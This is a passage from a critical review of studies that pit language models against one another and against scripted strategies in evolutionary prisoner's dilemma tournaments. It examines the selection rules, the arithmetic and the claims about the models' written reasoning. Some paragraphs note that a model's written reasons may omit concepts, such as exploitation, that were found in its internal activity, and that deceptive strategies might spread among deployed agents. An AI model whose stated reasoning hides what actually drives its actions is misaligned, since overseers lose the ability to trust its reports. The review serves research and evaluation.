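The payoffs are also inconsistent with the cooperation rates. A player with a given cooperation rate scores highest when its opponent always cooperates, which earns the player 3 points for each cooperative move and 5 for each defection. The last column below gives this maximum, calculated from the paper's payoffs.

| Players | Cooperation rate | Reported payoff | Highest possible payoff |
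|---|---|---|---|
| People against a fixed strategy | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
| People against a switching strategy | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| People against a model | 69.1% | 3.95 | 3.62 |
| Models against a fixed strategy | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| Models against a switching strategy | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |

Rounding could explain the difference only in the second row. Singh and colleagues may have used a different payoff scale, or calculated payoffs and cooperation rates over different rounds. They don't explain the gap, so neither column is safe to quote until someone does.

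What counts as adapting is also unclear. The table defines speed as the number of rounds a player needs to recover after its opponent switches strategy, yet it gives speeds for opponents that never switched. In the test where a cooperative opponent starts defecting, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly rose again. The paper interprets this as the models learning that defection is now best, but a model that had learned this would cooperate less and less.

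No published scores support the claim that the models are nice, provocable and generous. The paper's table of behavioural measures covers 13 scripted strategies but none of the models, and some of its entries are impossible. For example, it lists suspicious tit for tat as forgiving every defection and never retaliating, which is the reverse of that strategy's rule. The paper also counts the models' growing number of wins as a success, although a player can win a match only by defecting more often than its opponent.

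## How scores change the population

A tournament score shows how well a strategy did against the opponents that entered, but not what would happen if people dropped the losing strategies and more of them used the winners. Always defect, for example, earns most of its points from players that never retaliate, and those players do badly against it. If they disappeared, its score would fall. Researchers therefore add selection. After each tournament, they change the number of copies of each strategy according to a score called fitness, then run another tournament with the new mix.

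*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of selection, which requires variation, heredity and differences in how far each type spreads. An evolutionary tournament has all three because the entrants play differently, each copy plays as the original did, and the scores determine which strategies multiply.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give a safety reason for studying selection. If deceptive strategies consistently outcompete cooperative ones, deployed agents might drift towards exploitation whatever their original aims. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four games and found that selection increased cooperation once they added mechanisms that support it, such as repeating the game or letting players agree to contracts.

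### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics describe a population so large that chance plays no part. A type's share grows when it scores above the population average and shrinks when it scores below:

dx_i/dt = x_i[(Ax)_i − x·Ax].

Here x_i is the share of type i, and A is a table of the average score that each type earns against every other. (Ax)_i is type i's expected score against a randomly drawn opponent. x·Ax is the average score of the whole population, in which each type counts according to its share. (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's paper prints the equation without the square brackets, which would subtract the full average from every type, however small its share.)

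Here is A for three scripted strategies in ten-round matches:

| Score of | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate each start with a third of the population, they initially average 24.7, 23 and 20 points a match respectively. Always defect would therefore win a single round robin with equal numbers, and at first its share grows fastest. But as always cooperate shrinks, always defect has fewer players to exploit. Its share peaks at just under 40 per cent and then falls to zero, leaving a population of roughly five sixths tit for tat and one sixth always cooperate.

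The starting mix can also decide the result. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, considers a population containing only tit for tat and always defect. Under replicator dynamics, tit for tat dies out if its starting share is below a critical value, which is 1/17 (about 6 per cent) in ten-round matches. Below that share, tit-for-tat players meet one another too rarely to make up for the point they lose against each defector.

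Replicator dynamics take little compute because researchers only need to measure the payoff matrix A once. They can then calculate how the population changes without querying a language model for more moves. This assumes that the models play each opponent the same way whatever the rest of the population looks like, which might not be true of a model whose instructions describe the population.

### The Moran process

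The Moran process keeps the number of players fixed and includes chance. Willis and colleagues used it in 2025 to study strategies that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in ordinary language and GPT-4o then turned into programs. Every player plays every other, and its total score is its fitness. The simulation then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces a player chosen uniformly at random. These steps repeat until only one type remains.

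Take 12 players, of which four play tit for tat and eight always defect, in the same ten-round matches. Each tit-for-tat player scores 162 points and each defector 126. The chance that the copied player is a tit-for-tat player is

(4 × 162)/(4 × 162 + 8 × 126) = 39 per cent,

slightly more than its 33 per cent share of the population. The number of tit-for-tat players rises by one if a tit-for-tat player is the parent and a defector is the one to go, which has a 26 per cent chance. It falls by one with a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise stays the same. A good strategy can therefore lose ground for several steps, or disappear entirely.

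To interpret the outcome, we need to know what would happen without selection. If all 12 players had equal fitness, each would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the final population, so a type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. With four players of each of three types at the start (4:4:4), each type would take over in a third of runs. With a start of 8:2:2, the majority type would take over in two thirds of runs and each minority type in a sixth.

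*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) prints these neutral values beside the results for newer models, which makes the results much easier to judge. If an aggressive type takes over in half the runs, selection favoured it when the population started at 4:4:4 but worked against it when the population started at 8:2:2.

In the example above, tit for tat starts with a third of the players and takes over in 67 per cent of runs. This figure comes from a standard formula, which *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) sets out and checks against simulations. A single tit-for-tat player among eleven defectors takes over in 16 per cent of runs, almost twice the neutral 1/12. At first it scores 99 points to the defectors' 114, because it has no other tit-for-tat player to cooperate with.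 But if it gains two or three copies by chance, they start to outscore the defectors.

With three types, a result from one starting mix may not hold for another. In *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, Wang, Fu and colleagues distinguish a type that exceeds its neutral chance of taking over at any ratio of the other two from one that does so only at some ratios. Testing 4:4:4 and 8:2:2 can reveal some of this dependence, but not whether the first type's result depends on the ratio of the second to the third, because both starts have equal numbers of those two.

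In the Moran process, the size of the payoffs also helps determine the strength of selection. Adding 100 points to every match score would raise the scores in the Moran example to 1,262 and 1,226, leaving tit for tat with almost no advantage in being copied. The same change would not affect replicator dynamics, because the average would rise by as much as each strategy's score.

### Squared fitness and rounding

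Payne and Alloui-Cros update the whole population at once. They define a strategy's fitness, F, as its total score divided by its total number of moves in a phase, the name for one round robin in the series. If the strategy has N copies, its provisional number for the next phase is

N′ = N(F/F̄)².

F̄ is the unweighted mean fitness of all the strategies present, so a strategy with 16 copies counts the same as a strategy with one. Payne and Alloui-Cros square the ratio to strengthen selection. They then round each N′ to the nearest whole number and correct the total if it no longer equals the original population, usually 24.

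Rounding makes small differences in fitness disappear. Each strategy in the main tournaments starts with two copies. To gain a third, it needs N′ to reach 2.5, which requires

F/F̄ ≥ √(2.5/2) = 1.118.

A strategy with two copies loses one only if N′ falls below 1.5, which happens when F/F̄ is below √(1.5/2) = 0.866. Before any correction, two strategies can therefore differ in fitness by almost 29 per cent and both keep two copies.

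The thresholds depend on how many copies a strategy already has. The following figures were calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper.

| Copies now | Gains at least one copy at | Loses at least one copy below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.225 times the mean | 0.707 times the mean |
| 2 | 1.118 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 1.061 | 0.935 |
| 8 | 1.031 | 0.968 |
| 16 | 1.016 | 0.984 |

If a strategy has many copies, a small difference in score adds or removes one. A strategy with a single copy can score a quarter below the mean and still stay in the tournament, unless the correction removes it.

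Rounding also discards the fractions after every phase, so small advantages can't build up. Suppose one strategy always scores 1.1 times the mean and another 0.9 times. If Payne and Alloui-Cros carried the fractions forward, four updates would take the first from 2 copies to 4.3 and the second from 2 to 0.9, before any correction. With rounding, both still have 2 copies.

An unchanged population is weak evidence of an equilibrium. In one tournament with a 25 per cent termination probability, all twelve strategies kept two copies throughout, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a stable equilibrium. But the population would also stay the same if some strategies were consistently better but not by enough to cross the threshold. Researchers could test for an equilibrium by changing the starting numbers and checking whether the population returns to the same mix.

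### How the correction removes strategies

Replicator dynamics keep the total constant because the average fitness they subtract is weighted by each type's share. Payne and Alloui-Cros's formula doesn't keep it constant, so they adjust the total after rounding. If it is too high, they remove copies one at a time from the least fit strategy that still has any. If it is too low, they add copies of the fittest strategy.

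In an invented example, twelve strategies have two copies each. Two score 3.2 points a move, and the other ten score between 2.10 and 2.20, averaging 2.15. The overall mean is 2.325, so the formula and rounding give the two leaders four copies each and the others two. That makes 28 players, four too many. The correction removes both copies of the lowest scorer, then both copies of the next lowest.

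Two strategies died out in one phase, although they scored less than 5 per cent below others that kept both copies. Without the correction, a strategy with two copies would have to score below half the mean, or 1.16 points a move, to die out in one phase. A slightly different set of random match lengths could have eliminated two other strategies instead.

The tournament with a 75 per cent termination probability shows the same pattern. In its first update, Gemini and suspicious tit for tat each doubled from two copies to four, tit for tat kept its two, and gradual and prober each fell from two to none. But about three quarters of the matches lasted only one round, and gradual and prober cooperate in the first round, just as tit for tat does. Their early elimination is therefore poor evidence that they were much worse than tit for tat.

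### Mutation, population size and repeated runs

None of the three rules brings back an extinct strategy. That requires mutation, a chance that a player changes to another type. Without mutation, as *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) notes, the Moran process is certain to end with a single type. Even always cooperate and tit for tat, which score the same once defectors have gone, can't share the population indefinitely. So the disappearance of all but one type doesn't show that the others couldn't have coexisted with it.

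Willis, Zhao and colleagues include mutation in the population of 512 simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Each user has a language model and an attitude, either selfish or collective. Each of these has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random in every generation, which makes about 2.6 changes per generation across the population. No type can win permanently, so Willis and colleagues report the average mix of types over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

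Payne and Alloui-Cros use the word "mutation" more narrowly. In one tournament, they put a player that chooses its moves at random back into the population in each phase. This tests how the others cope with a persistently unpredictable opponent, but no other eliminated strategy can return.

Mutation can also push a population in a particular direction. Pilgrim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve arithmetic problems in a simulated market, and had the same model rewrite the prompts of successful agents to create replacements. In a control version, they removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent over 25 rounds. The rise was not statistically significant across ten runs, but it was large enough that, without the control, researchers could mistake a tendency in the rewriting for an effect of selection.

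Luck matters less in larger populations. If a type starts a Moran process with half the players and always has 10 per cent higher fitness than its only rival, it takes over in 64 per cent of runs with 12 players and in 99 per cent with 100. Larger populations also take longer to settle. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the average time to takeover grows roughly in proportion to N ln N when at least one of two strategies is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players using the other can't invade it. When the two can coexist, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may still be mixed when the simulation ends.

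Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Willis and colleagues (2025) ran each Moran condition 100 times. If a type's true chance of taking over is one third, its observed share of 100 runs will usually fall between 24 and 43 per cent. With 500 runs, the range narrows to 29 to 37 per cent. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for 500 runs, which matches this calculation.

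But these runs reuse the same programs. Each attitude has a pool of 25, and a player draws one from its pool for every match. More runs give a more precise estimate for those programs, but they don't show how much the result would change if the model wrote 25 new ones. To find out, researchers would need to have the model write new strategies several times and repeat the selection with each set.

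Payne and Alloui-Cros's single runs give no comparable margin of error. The copies in a tournament don't count as separate repetitions either, because what happens to one affects the others. Pilgrim and colleagues make this point about their own agents, which become more alike through inheritance, so they treat each run as one observation. In eight of the ten runs of one market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

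### What copying represents

Copying has a clear meaning in biology, but a language model doesn't reproduce because it has scored well. Somebody has to choose it. In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues interpret the Moran process as new entrants to a system adopting strategies that have already succeeded. In the 2026 study, they model users who compare results with a peer and may switch to the peer's model and attitude. User i copies user j with probability

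1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))),

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, is 1. A user copies a peer with the same payoff half the time. If the peer's payoff is 0.1 higher, the probability rises only to 52.5 per cent. Much of the switching therefore has little to do with success, but the small difference can still change a population over 2,000 generations.

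Users in this model see which assistant a peer has and how well it did, but not the rule it follows. This is a reasonable description of how someone chooses a commercial product, but the model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as structural rather than predictive. It shows where imitation of successful users would push the population, but not when or whether real users would get there.

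Developers who imitate a successful competitor might, for example, train their own system to retaliate more often. This changes how an existing player behaves instead of adding copies of another. Replicator dynamics, the Moran process and Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule all keep the types fixed, so they can represent this only as one predefined type replacing another. Representing the change within a player would require a different population model.

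Pilgrim and colleagues' market is closer to a business setting. Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt, and altered copies of successful agents' prompts replace them. One version of the market charged agents for the text they produced but didn't penalise wrong answers. The agents weren't told about the charge and received no feedback. Even so, answers became roughly half as long, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably. People who copy a model for its tournament score would likewise get its other habits, including some the score didn't measure.

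## An evolutionary tournament with GPT, Gemini and Claude models

Payne and Alloui-Cros combined scripted opponents, prompted models, varying match lengths and selection. They concluded that language models reason strategically, that models from different developers have distinctive and persistent styles of play, and that the reasons a model writes before a move help determine the move. The models' moves support these conclusions better than the population results do. The written reasons are the hardest evidence to interpret.

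All five models were small, and some were already old when the study appeared. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* cautioned that more advanced models might not show the same patterns. Newer models have long since superseded all five.

| Tournament | LLM agents | Chance of ending after each round | Moves by LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | gpt-3.5-turbo, gemini-1.5-flash | 10% | 4,229 |
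| Older pair | the same | 25% | 1,800 |
| Newer pair | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 10% | 5,290 |
| Newer pair | the same | 25% | 1,729 |
| Newer pair | the same | 75% | 1,572 |
| Newer pair, random put back | the same | 10% | 4,974 |
| Three models | gpt-4o-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, claude-3-haiku | 10% | 12,355 |

The first six tournaments each began with 24 players, with two copies each of the ten scripted strategies, a GPT model and a Gemini model. They ran for five phases of 276 matches each. In the tournament marked "random put back", a random player returned in every phase. The last tournament had 20 players, with four copies each of GPT, Gemini, Claude, the Bayesian player and random. The LLM agents made 31,949 moves in all and wrote a short reason for each.

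### Which players multiplied

The table gives the number of copies in the fifth phase of the first six tournaments.

| Strategy | Older, 10% | Older, 25% | Newer, 10% | Newer, 25% | Newer, 75% | Newer, 10%, random put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Bayesian player | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
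| Grim trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Prober | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Alternator, random, prober and suspicious tit for tat, which all defect without provocation, lost copies in all three 10 per cent tournaments. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift led with the older models, while the Bayesian player led with the newer ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that the older Gemini's low cooperation helped the earlier leaders, which became less effective once Gemini improved. But the Gemini players were only two of each scripted player's 23 opponents at the start. Each condition also ran only once, and different match lengths might have produced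 different winners.

In all three of these tournaments, the LLM agents ranked between sixth and eighth of the twelve strategies in average score per move. The researchers also stress that the models almost never died out, but surviving was easy. Even Random survived both 25 per cent tournaments, where the rounding in the update rule kept nearly every strategy at two copies.

The text and the tables sometimes disagree. According to the text, the older GPT model lost ground in the 25 per cent tournament because it cooperated too much. But in the table it keeps both copies throughout, and it scored slightly more per move than Gemini. The text also gives Gemini four copies at the end of the tournament with the random strategy put back, while the table gives three. Three is probably right, because the column then adds up to 24 and exactly matches the paper's measure of how much that population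 changed, 1.578.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that better models perform better. At 10 per cent, GPT's average rose from 2.67 points a move in the older version to 2.80 in the newer one, and Gemini's rose from 2.54 to 2.79. But both models changed at once, so each may have gained partly because the other had become more cooperative.

Their closer comparison, of the two Gemini versions against win-stay, lose-shift, also depends on luck. The newer version averaged 37.65 points a match over 20 matches, and the older one 29.34 over 38. A player can score at most 3n + 2 points in n rounds against win-stay, lose-shift, so the newer version's matches must have lasted at least about 12 rounds on average, compared with the 9.6 expected from the settings. Points per round would have been a fairer measure.

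### The 75 per cent tournament

In the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 4, 8 and 17, and finished with 16. Suspicious tit for tat held the other 8 places, and everything else had died out by the fourth phase. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves, compared with 95.7 per cent for GPT, which died out before the third phase.

At this setting constant defection is the best reply even to tit for tat, so Gemini's play suited the instructions. Its takeover is weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears, because suspicious tit for tat also multiplied, and that rule does not depend on how long a match will last. Most matches ended after one round, so the opening move was decisive, and both Gemini and suspicious tit for tat opened by defecting. Comparing tournaments gives better evidence. The same Gemini model cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when matches had a 10 per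 cent chance of ending and in 77 per cent when the chance was 25 per cent, a change that a fixed rule such as suspicious tit for tat could not have made.

GPT still punished defection, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as collapsing into "pure, unconditional cooperation". After an opponent had exploited it, GPT cooperated with a probability of 0.167, which fits one case in six, and they report five retaliations. Most matches ended before GPT had a chance to retaliate. Tit for tat, which also opens by cooperating, died out in the same phase.

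GPT's cooperation rate rose from 87 per cent at the 25 per cent setting to 96 per cent here, but this does not show that its strategy had become friendlier. About three quarters of all moves in this tournament were opening moves, and GPT seems always to have opened by cooperating. Its response to exploitation hardly changed.

The number of moves behind these figures is uncertain. The text says that GPT made 194 decisions and defected five times, which would be a cooperation rate of 97.4 per cent, not 95.7. Two copies playing 23 matches each for two phases should have made about 123 moves. Five defections in 116 moves would give 95.7 per cent, so 194 is probably a mistake.

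The researchers find it intriguing that GPT died out and Gemini took over even though their average scores were similar, at 2.17 and 2.21 points a move. The averages cover different periods. GPT played only in the first two phases, when many players still cooperated. Gemini's average includes the last two phases, when the only players left were Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, and both players earned 1 point in nearly every round. Selection favoured Gemini, but the whole population ended up earning about a third of what it would have earned through mutual cooperation.

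### How the models differed

Payne and Alloui-Cros call a model's response profile its "strategic fingerprint". The table shows how often each newer model cooperated, as a percentage. In each pair of moves, the model's own move comes first.

| Model and tournament | All moves | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 10% | 87.6 | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT, 25% | 87.1 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
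| GPT, 75% | 95.7 | 100 | 16.7 | no cases | no cases |
| GPT, 10%, random put back | 87.3 | 99.3 | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemini, 10% | 85.2 | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini, 25% | 76.8 | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini, 75% | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, 10%, random put back | 84.4 | 99.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |

GPT cooperated more than Gemini in every tournament. Among the older models, GPT cooperated about 80 per cent of the time at both termination probabilities, while Gemini cooperated 63 per cent of the time at 10 per cent termination and 47 per cent at 25 per cent. GPT was also consistently more likely to cooperate after being exploited. These differences recur so often that they are probably not due to chance, but the models ran at different temperature settings and every tournament used the same prompt.

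The paper goes further and calls Gemini "strategically ruthless", saying it exploits cooperative opponents. Outside the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini almost never broke off mutual cooperation. It usually kept defecting after a successful defection, but that is the best reply to the random and alternator strategies, and the profile doesn't separate those opponents from others. The field had no player that always cooperates, so the study never directly tested whether Gemini would exploit one.

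Small changes in the profiles mean little. As matches became shorter, Gemini's forgiveness fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as growing ruthlessness. They don't publish the number of cases, but a single cooperative move in 59 would give 1.7 per cent.

The two 10 per cent tournaments with the newer models show how much a profile can change for other reasons. Gemini's forgiveness was 3.4 per cent in the ordinary tournament and 11.0 per cent in the one with random put back. The researchers believe that Gemini learned to forgive the random player's defections. But the models carried no memory from one match to the next and, going by the paper's description of the instructions, weren't told that random would return. Random was also no more common, with a total of six copies over the five phases in both tournaments. The increase must therefore have come from the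 mix of other opponents, the histories that arose in the matches, or chance.

### Three models in one field

The last tournament is the only one that included Claude. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT with three. Random died out before the fourth phase. The models' cooperation rates and profiles were as follows, again in per cent:

| Model | All moves | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
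|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 95.8 | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT | 95.7 | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini | 92.5 | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |

Claude was by far the most forgiving, and it also returned to cooperation most often after its own successful defections. The Bayesian player cooperated after only 3.6 per cent of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it. Payne and Alloui-Cros observe that nice players need not come last, since Claude forgave more than GPT and still finished with more copies.

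GPT's fall from five copies in the third phase to three in the fourth may be due more to the update rule than to its forgiveness. Suppose that the three models and the Bayesian player all scored about 10 per cent above the mean, which random's poor score pulled down. The formula would then give Claude five copies and the other three strategies six each, for a total of 23. To get back to 20, the correction would take three copies from the lowest scorer. If that was GPT, it would drop to three copies despite scoring above the mean, and the population would exactly match the one in the paper.

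All three models cooperated at or near their highest rates in this tournament. The researchers infer that Gemini cooperates when it recognises that its opponents aren't simple automatons. A simpler explanation is that the other players were more cooperative. Of the original 20 players, only the four random ones regularly defected without provocation, and just one of those remained by the second phase. The ordinary 10 per cent tournament began with eight such players out of 24, and some lasted to the end.

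If everyone except the four troublesome strategies always cooperated with it, we estimate that a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated in about 89 per cent of its moves in the ordinary tournament and 97 per cent in the last one. Its rate would have risen by 8 percentage points even though it can't recognise anything. GPT's rate rose by 8 points and Gemini's by 7.

This doesn't explain why GPT cooperated after 47 per cent of exploitations instead of 16 per cent. The instructions gave the history of moves but, as far as the paper describes them, didn't identify the opponent. In that history, a language model that keeps cooperating looks the same as tit for tat. GPT may have forgiven a lone defection after a long cooperative spell more readily than one by prober, which defects for good once it has met retaliation. The profile can't show this because it takes into account only the previous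 round.

Later work also suggests that models don't cooperate more simply because they recognise the opponent. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. A model's apparent favouritism towards copies of itself depended on whether it inferred that the other player would choose as it did. It cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a copy. Researchers could test the claim about Gemini by replacing the other LLM agents with scripted strategies that cooperate equally often and checking whether Gemini's cooperation falls.

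### Coding the written reasons

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, code a random tenth of the reasons, about 3,200. Claude 3 Haiku had also played in the last tournament. The two models recorded whether each reason referred to the length of the match explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent.

The coders agreed on match length in 84.0 per cent of cases and on the opponent in 86.6 per cent. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

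κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The Gemini coder found a hypothesis about the opponent in 73.0 per cent of reasons, and the Claude coder found one in 85.5 per cent. Two coders answering at random in those proportions would agree 66.3 per cent of the time. These two agreed 86.6 per cent of the time, so κ = (0.866 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663) = 0.60. For match length, κ was 0.75. The paper's methods section gives a single κ of 0.79, which matches neither value.

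The coders disagreed about whether models were modelling their opponents because they used different definitions. Gemini required a guess at the opponent's type, such as tit for tat. Claude accepted any reason that depended on the opponent's earlier moves, so a model that copied the opponent's last move and gave that move as its reason counted as modelling its opponent.

The paper's figures for match length are also inconsistent. According to the text, Gemini considered match length in 94 per cent of its reasons and GPT in 76 per cent. Adding up the paper's separate counts for each termination setting gives 70 per cent for Gemini and 58 per cent for GPT. Gemini mentioned it more often in both sets of figures. The gap was widest in the 75 per cent tournament, where Gemini referred to match length in 146 of 148 coded reasons and GPT in 3 of 10.

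### Do the reasons drive the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model's written reason determines its move, rather than justifying a move the model was going to make anyway or having little to do with it. Each reason comes before its move in one continuous text, so it can constrain the choice. They add that the content of the reasons varies systematically with both the moves and the events of the match, which they wouldn't expect if the reasons were mere by-products.

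When an opponent had just defected, GPT retaliated 76 per cent of the time if its reason contained a hypothesis about the opponent, and never if it didn't. For Gemini the figures were 97 and 85 per cent. This correlation is partly a result of the coding, because a model explaining why it is retaliating will almost inevitably mention the opponent's defection, and Claude counted that mention as modelling the opponent.

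Gemini also modelled its opponent less often after a defection (in 70 per cent of its reasons) than after cooperation (79 per cent). The researchers say that a system inventing justifications afterwards would have no cause to change them in this way. But the prompt includes the match history, which could influence the reason and the move separately. Pooling the tournaments may also have produced some of the drop, because in the 75 per cent tournament opponents mostly defected and Gemini mostly wrote about match length instead of its opponents.

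Their better argument that the models' stated reasons influence their moves comes from mistakes in those reasons. When Gemini wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds instead of 1.33, it cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. GPT once cooperated after writing that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent, the random strategy, had just defected. If the models had chosen their moves from the true history and settings and made up the reasons afterwards, these errors should not have affected play. But a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a mistaken reason that fits, and two examples can't show which explanation is right.

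In other examples, even a correct reason may not have determined the model's move. Gemini recognised alternator's pattern after seven rounds and decided to defect. The researchers present this as a clear case of reasoning in action, but Gemini itself noted that defecting would be better even if the pattern broke. Claude once justified defecting against random by citing the high probability that the match would end. In another match against random, with the same 10 per cent probability of ending, it considered how long the match might last and cooperated.

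Researchers can directly test the link between a model's stated reason and its move by changing the reason and seeing whether the move changes. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* came close to this in 250 games between a DeepSeek model and five scripted strategies. The researchers tracked the model's view of the opponent and its likely move after each sentence of its reasoning. They also removed one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed.

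The model's view of the opponent was usually fixed before its move was, and the typical move became final only 98 per cent of the way through the reasoning. This supports the idea that the reasoning contributes to the choice. It contrasts with earlier findings, cited in the paper, that reasoning models often decide early and that the remaining text has little effect.

But when the researchers decoded the model's internal activity, they found signs of concepts, such as exploitation and punishment, that the written reasons didn't mention. In one round against tit for tat, they could detect the word "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it. A written reason can therefore influence a move without including everything that influenced it. GPT-4o mini's short paragraphs may also work differently from this DeepSeek model's long reasoning.

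In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used poker to test separately whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision, either of which can be called "faithfulness". When Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a decision explicitly, it carried out a different one only 0.7 per cent of the time. Its stated decisions followed less reliably from its reasoning. Wang had the model write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify a bet, the rule for choosing and its decision. In about a third of the errors that could be classified, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. Almost all of these decisions were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

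GPT's reasoning in the 75 per cent tournament has the same gap. In one example, it stated the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate to build trust for later rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this almost a non sequitur. GPT made the move it had decided on, but that decision didn't follow from the probability it had stated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found a related gap inside models, which often contained useful information about a game but didn't reliably use it when choosing a move. For GPT-5.4 mini, this gap mostly disappeared in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three.

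Another test is to remove the reasoning altogether. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that without explicit reasoning, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however much history they saw. It associates systematic retaliation with the runs in which models did reason. Asking a model for reasons can evidently change how it plays, so the reasons probably influence its moves, but they may not accurately describe why it chose them. A direct test of this in Payne and Alloui-Cros's study would be to correct Gemini's figure of four rounds to 1.33, let it continue writing from there, and see whether it still cooperated.

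### Newer models

The styles that Payne and Alloui-Cros found did not persist in the developers' later models. Affonso tested the two newer models from their study in matches with a known end and also found OpenAI's more cooperative, with GPT-4o mini cooperating 50.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 per cent. The order reversed in later versions, with GPT-5 Mini cooperating 6.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. Model size explains part of OpenAI's drop, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

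Gemini's reluctance to forgive has lasted longer. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after 0.3 per cent of its opponents' defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8 per cent. Claude has changed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5 per cent of defections, while Claude 3 Haiku's rate by the same measure must have been between 40 and 63 per cent. The opponents differed between the studies, and the largest models played each condition only once, but the gap for Claude is too large to dismiss easily.

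Nobody appears to have rerun the seven tournaments with models from 2026, although the code is public. The closest later study is *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, which also used five phases with selection. It included 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, along with 13 scripted strategies and three learning algorithms, and varied match length, temperature and what the players could remember. Most of the language models kept cooperating even when matches were likely to be very short. Only GPT-5-mini adapted its play to the length of the match in a sophisticated way.

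In this study, an OpenAI model made the adjustment that only Gemini had made in 2025. It is less clear how much GPT-5-mini adapts and how much it simply defects, because Affonso found that it also rarely cooperated in ten-round matches, even after its opponent had cooperated.

Other recent experiments use only parts of the design. Zúñiga Bolívar applied selection to newer models, but the players were programs the models had written in advance. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models with scripted partners in a six-player game and then calculated which models would spread, leaving the scripted players out of that competition. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, found similar differences between GPT, Claude and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises, which had no scripted players.

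## Tournaments between programs written by language models

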